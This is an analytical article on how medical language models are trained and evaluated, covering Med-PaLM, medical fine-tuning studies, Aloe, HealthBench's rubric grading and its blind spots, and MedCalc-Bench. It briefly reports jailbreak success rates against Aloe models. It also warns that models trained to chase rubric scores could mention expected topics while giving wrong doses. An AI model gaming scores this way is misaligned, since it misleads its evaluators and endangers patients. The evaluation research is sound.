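Forum replies and web pages make unreliable training data, so an obvious remedy is to have clinicians write the examples. Google tried this in 2022 with Med-PaLM, a medical version of one of its general models. Other clinicians rated the model far higher after Google trained it on just 40 examples from clinicians. Google didn't compare expert-written examples with scraped ones, so the result doesn't show which work better, and nobody has settled the question since.

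### Forty examples and a frozen model

Google started with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, pre-trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, social media conversations, books, news, Wikipedia and computer code. Flan-PaLM is the same model after further training to follow instructions. It set a record on MedQA (67.6%), but clinicians found serious gaps in its answers to the kind of question patients ask.

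Ordinary fine-tuning would have changed all 540 billion parameters, which is expensive and usually takes many examples. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, used a cheaper method that they call instruction prompt tuning. The model receives three things in order:

1. A "soft prompt", a short series of number lists in a position where words would normally go.
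2. A written prompt with instructions, worked examples or both.
3. The patient's question.

Training changes only the soft prompt. It looks for the numbers *s* that make the clinicians' answers most probable over the 40 examples, while the model's own parameters θ stay fixed:

maximize over *s*: Σ log P(clinician's answer | *s*, written prompt, question; θ)

The team drew questions at random from three collections: common health searches, questions that the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and questions about medicines. Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote the answers. They then dropped any question they felt they couldn't answer ideally, for example because nobody knew the necessary facts, which left forty examples.

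This was a sensible way to choose examples, but it probably removed most cases in which the best reply is "nobody knows" or "I need to ask you something first". "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", a common search, has a good general answer. To help the son who asks about ibuprofen for his mother, a model needs to ask about her tablets and kidneys, and it would learn little about asking such questions from examples chosen this way.

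### How clinicians rated the answers

The team tested the models on 140 other questions from the same collections. One panel of clinicians wrote answers. A different panel of nine, based in the United States, Britain and India, rated those answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source of each. They used 12 criteria, including agreement with scientific consensus, the extent and likelihood of harm, missing content, bias, and signs of good or bad reasoning. Five people in India with no medical background judged whether the answers were helpful and addressed what the questioner wanted to know.

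The table gives the final figures, which Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) published in *Nature* under the same title.

| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM (untuned) | Med-PaLM (tuned) | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Carry a possible harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leave out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
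| Contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The improvements in consensus, harm and missing content are too large to be chance. The increase in incorrect content may well be chance, since it amounts to about four answers in 140. But Med-PaLM still did far worse than the clinicians on that measure, with incorrect content in about 26 of its answers and two of theirs.

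Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on harm, which is odd because it made many more incorrect or inappropriate statements. Perhaps most of its errors were trivial. The harm ratings are also the least certain, because raters had to imagine what a reader might do with an answer. Singhal and colleagues took their harm scale from a system for reporting real incidents in hospitals, and they describe the ratings as subjective estimates.

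Only one clinician rated each answer, so the results include no measure of agreement between raters. To prepare the raters' instructions, the team had three clinicians rate 25 practice answers from each collection and revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. Still, the physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated the risks, and a second rater for each answer might have changed the harm figures considerably.

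### Whether the clinicians' examples caused the gain

The experiment compared a tuned model with an untuned one, so it is good evidence that tuning on these 40 examples helped. It can't show that 40 replies from HealthCareMagic's doctors would have helped less. The untuned model also had some expert help, since clinicians had chosen the worked examples in its written prompts, typically five for each collection of consumer questions.

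Forty answers can't have taught the model much medicine, so most of the facts in Med-PaLM's answers must have come from PaLM's pre-training, which included a great deal of unchecked web text. The clinicians' examples more plausibly taught it how to write a good answer, by listing the likely causes, mentioning the warning signs and explaining when to see a doctor. Examples from a competent medical writer might have taught it the same habits.

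Length may explain part of the result. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning made the answers more detailed, which reduced omissions but left more room for errors. In Google's later measurements, Med-PaLM's median answer to these questions was about 566 characters long, compared with about 338 for the clinicians' answers.

One published example, a question about how to stop diarrhea, shows how length can affect a rating. A physician's short answer recommends fluids and light meals, and warns against taking Imodium if the cause is an infection. The rater considered this answer incomplete. Med-PaLM's longer answer covers possible causes, suggests bananas and salted crisps, and recommends seeing a doctor if the problem lasts more than a few days, but it omits the warning about Imodium, arguably the most useful advice in either answer.

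Style probably explains only part of the improvement. A longer answer gives a model more chances to contradict the scientific consensus, yet agreement with it rose by about 31 percentage points. And if clinicians' examples lead a model to mention warning signs, patients benefit even when the model has learned no new facts.

A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on 40 clinician-written answers and another copy on 40 forum replies of similar length and topic, then have more than one clinician rate each of the models' answers. The test would need repeating with several different sets of 40, since one set could be unusually good or bad. All of this would cost little compared with training PaLM.

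### Med-PaLM 2

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a new base model, PaLM 2, and ordinary fine-tuning in place of the soft prompt. The training data now combined clinicians' answers to consumer questions with the training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, which are exam questions from websites.

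The team also changed how the model produced answers. For exam questions, it generated 11 answers with reasoning, then used them all as input to generate an improved answer. It repeated this second step 33 times and took the most common result. For difficult clinical questions, it split its first answer into claims, searched Google for evidence on them, summarized the results and generated a new answer without the first one as input.

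Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA. On the 140 consumer questions, physicians' ratings of answers from Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and other physicians did not differ significantly. The team therefore asked physicians to compare pairs of answers to 1,066 questions. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine measures; the exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, the same weakness as before. They judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. Its answers were longer still, with a median of 794 characters on the original 140 questions.

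A smaller test, closer to clinical work, used 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while caring for patients. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, but both specialists and generalists preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. The specialist raters considered 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists'. Twenty questions are too few to show whether the model is as safe as a physician.

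Google also searched the base model's training text for test questions. It found 893 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions it used for testing, or 21%. Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% on those and 70.5% on the rest. For MedQA, Google found only 12 of the 1,273 questions. It searched only for the text of the questions, so it may have counted some that appeared without their answers.

When asked questions meant to provoke harmful or biased answers, Med-PaLM 2 gave answers with a low risk of harm 90.6% of the time, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM. But Google changed the base model, training method, data and prompts at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better examples.

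### Experiments that change only the data

To measure the effect of data quality, researchers have to keep the model and the amount of data the same. *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* (2025) reports the closest thing to such a comparison between web text and expert-curated data. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 2 billion tokens of medical web text, filtered for safety and relevance. They trained another on 2 billion tokens from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. The copy trained on web text matched or beat the one trained on UMLS on a range of multiple-choice questions.

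That result favors filtered web text, but the comparison was lopsided. UMLS consists mainly of terms and the links between them, so the experiment compared prose with something like a dictionary. A comparison with 2 billion tokens of textbooks or clinical guidelines would have been fairer. In addition, a GPT model generated some of the test questions.

Other experiments control the amount of data but leave clinicians out. *Scaling Arabic Medical Chatbots Using Synthetic Data* (2025) compares 40,000 training records from ChatGPT-4o with 40,000 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model scored higher with ChatGPT's records, but the measure was BERTScore, which can be higher when texts share a style. In the study's most striking improvement, LLaMA-2-7B scored 67.25 after training on 20,000 real records and 75.03 after training on 100,000 real and synthetic ones. Both the source and the amount of data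 changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

*Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (2024) varied the quality of the training examples while keeping their number constant, then varied the number while keeping quality constant. Models trained on better-sourced examples cited better sources, and the researchers concluded that quality mattered more than quantity. The examples were synthetic and not medical.

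*Enhancing LLMs for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* (2025) compares expert and machine labels for training models to find difficult terms in hospital notes. For three of the models, training on machine-labeled notes did not beat training on expert-labeled ones, even though a program can produce thousands of labels. This is only modest support for paying experts, because picking out terms is a much narrower task than answering a patient.

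Alber and colleagues' experiment with The Pile is still the cleanest, because their models differed only in a small amount of false training text. It supports keeping false claims out of training data, but it doesn't show that a clinician's true sentence is better training data than a true sentence from the web.

### The dispute over medical fine-tuning

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly whether extra medical training improves on a good general model. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, they compared ten medical language models with the general models those were built from. Each pair differed only in the medical training, which often used PubMed articles.

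On questions about real clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. The team then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. After that, the medical versions scored only 1.6 points higher on average on tests of medical knowledge and had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

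Jeong and colleagues also explain why developers had reported larger gains. Some never compared their medical model with its own base model. One team fine-tuned its model on MedMCQA and then compared it with a rival that had not been fine-tuned on it. Developers often used the same prompt for every model, although a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. None of the nine medical model releases they reviewed included a test of whether the gains could be due to chance.

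The same researchers had reached a similar conclusion with seven medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), so the two papers don't count as independent confirmation. Their explanation is still convincing. Recent general models may already have been trained on the medical articles that developers add later, since corpora such as The Pile include such articles.

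Warner and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in their 2026 Medmarks study. They left out older medical models as outdated and tested six recent ones on 19 automatically scored benchmarks. The table shows the average win rates of five of these six models against the other models in the study.

| General model | Medical version | General win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
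| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The MedGemma results are the best evidence, since the medical versions did better on most of the benchmarks. The other comparisons are weaker evidence. AntAngelMed's win rate elsewhere in the paper is 0.489 and Ling Flash's is 0.487, which would leave almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and its base model doesn't, so some of its advantage may come from that reasoning rather than from medical training. A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3 30B, narrowly beat it. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on these benchmarks but clearly higher on free-text questions, by 0.568 to 0.516.

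*Tug of Watts* (2026) also reports gains from medical fine-tuning, which raised Qwen3-14B's average score on four sets of medical questions from 74.73% to 81.03%. The gains were largest on the harder sets, such as MedQA and MedMCQA.

Both sides may be right, because they tested different models and used different tests. No model appears in both Jeong and colleagues' study and Warner and colleagues'. Many of the older medical models had only been trained on more research articles, whereas developers now train models on questions, worked reasoning and graded answers. The clearest gains are on exam-style questions, and the worst results in Jeong and colleagues' study were on hospital notes. Warner and colleagues also used one prompt per benchmark for all models and report no significance test for these gains, so their method doesn't rule out two of the problems that Jeong and colleagues had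 identified.

A hospital should therefore give little weight to the word "medical" in a model's name. It can test the medical model and the base model on its own notes and questions, choosing a prompt for each model separately.

### How Aloe mixes human and machine-written examples

Few developers publish enough detail to show where their medical training examples came from, but the Barcelona Supercomputing Center does. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) describe four models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They released the training data as well as the models.

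| Training examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| "Real" medical examples from public datasets | 925,000 |
| Examples in those datasets that GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote | 225,000 |
| New medical examples made with Llama 3.1 70B | 420,000 |
| General examples, to preserve other skills | 400,000 |

Language models therefore wrote all or part of about 41% of the medical examples. The team collected the rest, which it called "real", from 17 existing datasets, so clinicians didn't necessarily write them for this purpose.

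Most of the new examples are existing questions with added explanations. The team gave Llama a question and its correct answer, and asked for step-by-step reasoning that led to it. For one set of Spanish exam questions, they had Llama try again until its answer matched the key. Relying on the key keeps Llama from drifting to a wrong answer, but if the key itself is wrong, Llama produces a persuasive argument for the error. If MedQA's 10,178 training questions are mislabeled at the 2.9% rate that physicians found in its test set, about 295 of them would get such an argument. Half of the new examples, about 210,000, came from a part of PubMedQA in which a program had generated the questions.

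The team removed duplicates, used a language model to find and delete likely test questions, and dropped the 10% of examples that scored lowest on an automatic measure of quality and complexity. No clinician checked the medical content in any of these steps. In a later stage, the models learned which of two answers is better, and GPT-4 had ranked the medical answers used for this.

Aloe's gains on exam questions depended on the base model. The average score rose by 3.4 points for the small Qwen model and 2.2 for the large one, compared with the general versions that Qwen's developers released. The Llama models gained 0.7 and 0.1 points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that Meta had already trained Llama thoroughly, perhaps on medical data.

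Another possible reason is their method. After the medical training, they combined each model's parameters with those of the developer's general version. For the large Llama model, they gave Meta's version four times the weight of their own. The merged model scored exactly the same as Meta's version on MedQA and MedMCQA, which is unsurprising if it was mostly Meta's model. For the large Qwen model, they gave the medical version more than seven times the weight of the general one.

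Forty-nine physicians in Spain chose between pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit. They made 695 choices across all six pairings of the two large Aloe models and the two large general ones, and no model won significantly more often than its opponent. But each pairing received only about 116 choices on average, so a model would have needed to win roughly 60% of them for the result to be significant. The study could easily have missed a modest preference.

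The medical training data slightly improved the models' knowledge, but training on examples of safe and unsafe replies had a larger effect. Among prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 7% for the large Llama model and from 14% to 8% for the large Qwen model, but rose from 17% to 22% for the small Llama model. A clinic that wants to run a small model on its own computers would have to test the safety of that exact model, because results from a larger one with the same training may not apply.

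## Conversations and grading criteria written by physicians: HealthBench

Clinicians' ratings of Med-PaLM's answers applied only to those answers, so Google had to recruit raters again for the next model. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, physicians wrote the grading criteria once, and a language model applies them to the replies of any new model. This works fairly well for checking whether a reply contains what a physician expected, but badly for catching mistakes that no physician expected, such as a wrong dose.

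### What the dataset contains

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and the tested model must write the next reply in each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

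The criteria have a clearer origin than the conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations partly by having a language model write them and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, then selected for difficulty. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "real conversations" as a feature and then calls them "realistic", which is more accurate. Nobody knows whether real patients would leave out the same facts as the patients in these conversations.

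Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The largest are health care in different countries and settings (22%) and uncertain situations (21%). Seeking missing information makes up 12% and recognizing emergencies about 10%. Of the grading criteria, 39% concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest concern awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

### How points become a score

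A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The grading model reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, decides whether the reply meets it, and repeats this for every criterion. The score is:

score = points from all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

The invented rubric below is for the son who asks whether his mother can take ibuprofen. The first reply is one sentence telling him not to give her any until a pharmacist has checked her tablets. The second asks good questions and suggests a safer painkiller, but also tells him that ibuprofen is fine with any blood-pressure tablet.

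| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which tablets she takes | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asks about kidney disease | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Advises against ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Suggests acetaminophen in the meantime | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure tablet | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Total | 25 available | 8 | 8 |

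Both replies score 8/25, or 32%, although the first protects the woman's kidneys and the second endangers them. The formula adds up the points, so good statements can offset a dangerous one. A reply containing only the false assurance would score −36%, but according to Inspect Evals, the average over all conversations can't fall below zero.

*ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold: a reply scores zero unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. This would penalize the short, safe reply for covering too little. A rule better suited to safety would fail any reply that meets a seriously negative criterion, whatever else it contains.

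### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether sample replies met certain criteria and compared their judgments with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

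As a grader, GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure averages how well a grader identifies criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it doesn't. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.43. When OpenAI compared physicians with one another, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves.

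However, the check used only 34 criteria that many conversations share, and most criteria apply to a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may grade these more specific criteria better, since it is easier to see whether a reply names a certain drug than whether it is suitably cautious.

The choice of grader can change a score. When Inspect Evals reran the test on 250 conversations with a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in OpenAI's own test. The smaller sample may explain some of that gap, but the sample's margin of error is only about 4 points either way. Two HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same model graded both.

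### Scores for models and physicians

OpenAI has published these scores for three of its models:

| Model | All conversations | 1,000 hard conversations | The 34 shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

The last column covers behavior that physicians agreed was important, such as sending a patient with an emergency to a hospital. Even GPT-4o met most of those criteria, so its low overall score must come largely from missing other details. The few percent of these criteria that the best model missed can still include the most serious failures.

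Physicians who answered without AI scored 13%, partly because many criteria reward completeness and a doctor who types a few sentences can't satisfy eleven of them. Physicians who could see replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as those models alone (49%), so by this measure the physicians didn't improve on the models' replies.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for US health professionals. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's 525 tasks as real, heavily vetted queries from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. The physicians wanted help with diagnosis and treatment, writing and documentation, or finding evidence. Each task has a physician-written rubric, with only about two criteria on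 average.

OpenAI made the test hard on purpose and used several levels of physician scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that four in ten everyday replies are bad. In a separate test before the launch, doctors rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' replies safe and accurate across 6,924 conversations from their daily work.

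Physicians also wrote replies to the benchmark's tasks, with unlimited time and access to the web. They scored 43.7, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (48.1). GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical literature. The physicians' lower score is notable because choosing tasks on which models fail should have favored them.

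Length is a less likely explanation here than in the original test. OpenAI adjusts the Professional scores for it because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, length can influence automated grading. But the comparison still measures how well a written reply fits a rubric, and doesn't cover what else a physician on a ward can do, such as examine the patient, call a colleague and reassess the next morning.

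OpenAI's latest score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page, which collects published results, is 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. According to the page, Anthropic scores the benchmark differently, so its figures aren't comparable.

The absolute scores also depend on how physicians phrased the criteria. Some combine several requirements (a hypothetical example is "stops the ibuprofen and repeats the kidney test"). In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into their parts and regraded six models' replies with two different graders. Every average score fell, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, perhaps because the graders had given full credit to replies that met only part of a criterion. The order of the six models didn't change, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores.

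### A developer that tests its own models

OpenAI created both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and it supplies the graders as well as some of the models being tested. GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional, so when it was tested in April, it graded its own replies. OpenAI writes in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that it uses both benchmarks to measure its progress. Even if it never trains on the test questions, its staff can keep the changes that raise its scores, while competitors may have been working toward other goals.

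This is a reason for caution, not evidence of cheating. Because the data are public, outsiders were able to find most of the faults described in this section. Dixit and Hosseini's study also provides a little evidence on whether graders favor their own replies, since both of its graders were among the six models tested. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's replies 45.6, while the GLM grader gave them 48.2. The GLM grader scored GLM's replies only 0.9 points higher than the Qwen grader did, a smaller gap than for three other models. Neither grader clearly favored its own replies, though GPT-5.4 might behave differently.

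In Inspect Evals' rerun, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 both scored about 50%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (44%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42%). But GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, graded the replies. A hospital comparing vendors should use a grading model from a company that isn't in the comparison, and have its own clinicians check a sample.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know why physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases used to check the grader. They fitted a statistical model that divides each yes-or-no judgment into parts:

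judgment = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect captures how lenient a physician is in general. The criterion effect captures how easy a criterion is to meet.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders aren't the problem. The criterion also explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

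Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole remainder as noise in physicians' judgments, which overstates the problem. Their model has no term for the quality of the reply, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies on which the physicians agree. A rough calculation can separate the two. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, which was 22%:

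0.22 / 2 = 0.11

0.11 / 0.1807 ≈ 61% of all the variation

After subtracting the 2.4% due to general leniency, nearly 60% of the variation comes from physicians judging the same reply differently. The other fifth or so comes from differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

Even so, agreement was modest. Physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but because they usually answered "met", they would agree in about 65% by chance alone. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the agreement among Bologna and colleagues' physicians on correctness but above their agreement on risks.

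The data can't explain much more, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. If one answers "met" and the other "not met", there is no majority, and nobody can tell whether one made a mistake or physicians in general are evenly split. No physician judged the same case twice, either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were as inconsistent, adding more graders to each case would average out some of the noise but wouldn't reveal a hidden pattern.

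Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%). They apparently find it easier to agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled than one like the son's, which leaves out the names of the tablets. Question writers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts, but this would also make the test less like the messages patients send. Missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the disagreement.

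These disagreements have a limited effect on comparisons between models, because random differences largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations, though a shared blind spot would not. The data also can't show whether two physicians would have written the same criteria, and they might disagree about that even more.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues looked for such blind spots by adding one error at a time to a reply and checking whether its score fell. They worked in five steps:

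1. o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions and the HealthBench Professional tasks.
2. Two models decided which of 13 types of error would fit each reply. Farrow and colleagues used an error type only if both models agreed.
3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted one error and left the rest of the reply nearly unchanged.
4. A program checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or care.
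5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered replies separately with the same rubric.

In one example, a reply about a child's ear infection recommended a painkiller "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen", and the altered version recommended one "like aspirin". In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness that affects the brain and liver.

Twelve reviewers judged whether the errors could change a patient's diagnosis or care. Five were doctors, and the others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers examined each of the 117 pairs of replies, and in 80.3% of these reviews they judged that the errors could have this effect.

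On HealthBench, the error lowered the score in 31.1% of 1,921 pairs, left it unchanged in 57.7% and raised it in 11.2%. On HealthBench Professional, it lowered the score in 7.0% of 1,723 pairs, left it unchanged in 89.2% and raised it in 3.7%.

| Error inserted | Reviews that expected it to change care | HealthBench score fell | HealthBench score rose | Professional score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
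| Too little urgency | 100% | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 6% | 14% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 5% | 23% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 47% | 12% | 7% |
| Important step left out | 94% | 34% | 11% | 10% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| Finding applied too broadly | 67% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 14% | 6% |
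| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 16% | 5% |
| Unjustified certainty | 67% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood-pressure target | 100% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

The remaining type, failing to ask for necessary information, occurred in too few pairs to measure (6 and 14). Some other rows are also based on few pairs, with 42 HealthBench pairs for an extra diagnosis and 44 for an unsafe drug.

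Detection was probably even worse than the third column suggests. An error shouldn't improve a reply, so most of the score increases must come from inconsistent grading, which presumably lowers scores about as often as it raises them. Subtracting the increases leaves about 20 errors detected per 100 on HealthBench and 3 on Professional. For wrong doses, the figures are about 8 and zero.

The rubrics are best at catching errors that a physician foresaw. Someone writing a rubric about chest pain will naturally include a criterion for calling an ambulance, so a reply that recommends waiting loses points. But hardly anyone writes a criterion for every dose a model might get wrong. In the ibuprofen rubric, a reply that suggested ten times the safe dose of acetaminophen would still earn 5 points for suggesting acetaminophen. Professional's very short rubrics leave even more unchecked.

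The experiment is limited because a model inserted the errors, and natural mistakes may come with other faults that lower the score. The original replies may also have contained errors, since nobody verified them. HealthBench's designers wanted to measure overall quality, so one wrong number in a long reply may reasonably count for little. But that is a weak reason to ignore a hundredfold overdose, which made no difference to the score in one of Farrow and colleagues' examples.

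Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 as the grader didn't solve the problem, and ties remained the most common result. Adding a criterion for each type of error worked better. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments on part of HealthBench. But it also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones that weren't in its training data.

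Farrow and colleagues also tried searching the web for evidence on each claim, using 380 pairs in which both replies had the same rubric score. The search detected about 78% of the inserted errors but flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, but if most were false alarms, the method has the same weakness as Alber and colleagues' knowledge graph.

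The blind spots could become more harmful if developers train models to raise their rubric scores. A model would gain points by mentioning more of the expected topics and lose none for giving a wrong dose. Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### Physicians' opinion or published evidence

A different objection is that the criteria rest on physicians' opinions. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without explaining why one point matters more than another. The criteria aren't linked to the strength of the medical evidence behind them, so a reader can't tell whether a "correct" reply follows an authoritative guideline. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines with GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence.

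The objection is fair for criteria about medical facts. If a physician awards 8 points for recommending a certain drug, a hospital would want to know whether the recommendation is based on several large trials or on one clinic's usual practice. A criterion with no source can also become outdated without anyone noticing, as MedQA's answer keys can.

But guidelines leave out much of what happens in these conversations. They may cover when ibuprofen is dangerous, but not whether to ask a worried son about kidney disease before or after telling him to wait. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the shared criteria, and the models classified about 70% as value judgments rather than facts or procedures. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is approximate. RealMedQA started from guidelines instead and showed a similar gap, since few of its guideline recommendations fully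 answered a plausible question.

Automatic criteria would also have some of the problems that Farrow and colleagues found. A criterion copied from a guideline can specify the right dose for one drug, but it can't cover every other drug that a model might mention. Guidelines also differ between countries and are often based on expert opinion where trials are lacking.

Physicians could combine the two approaches by citing a dated guideline for each criterion about a dose, drug or threshold, and marking the other criteria as their own judgment. A hospital could then update the cited criteria when a guideline changes, and ask its own clinicians whether they agree with the rest.

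## Reference answers drafted by models and checked by physicians: MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute clinical scores. Older language models drafted its reference answers and people checked them, whereas for HealthBench, physicians wrote the grading criteria and a model applied them. A later audit suggests that at least a fifth of the original answers in the test set are wrong or impossible to compute. But physicians reviewed only the answers a model selected, so nobody knows how many errors remain among the rest.

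### Computing a score from a patient's notes

Doctors use clinical calculators to turn facts about a patient into a number that guides care. LACE, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital soon after discharge. A 72-year-old man with heart failure and diabetes might be admitted as an emergency and stay four days, having visited the emergency department twice in the previous five months. He would score 11, with 4 points for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for his heart failure and diabetes, and 2 for the earlier visits. To calculate this score, a model has to find those facts in the notes and know how many points each is worth.

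Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, chose 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. They built the 1,047 test cases in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 searched about 180,000 public patient notes, mostly published case reports, for patients who suited each calculator.
2. GPT-4 extracted the necessary values, such as age, diagnoses and blood results.
3. People checked and corrected those values.
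4. A separate program for each calculator computed the answer.

Only 34 calculators had a usable note after the check. The other 21 each got 20 notes that were written by clinicians or generated from templates, so about 40% of the test cases don't describe a real patient.

The main text credits the checking to "medical professionals", and the supplement to the paper's authors. Both may be true, since many of the authors work at medical schools. But the job was large and tedious, because the checkers had to compare about 5,600 values with the notes (an average of 5.4 per case), and most were probably right.

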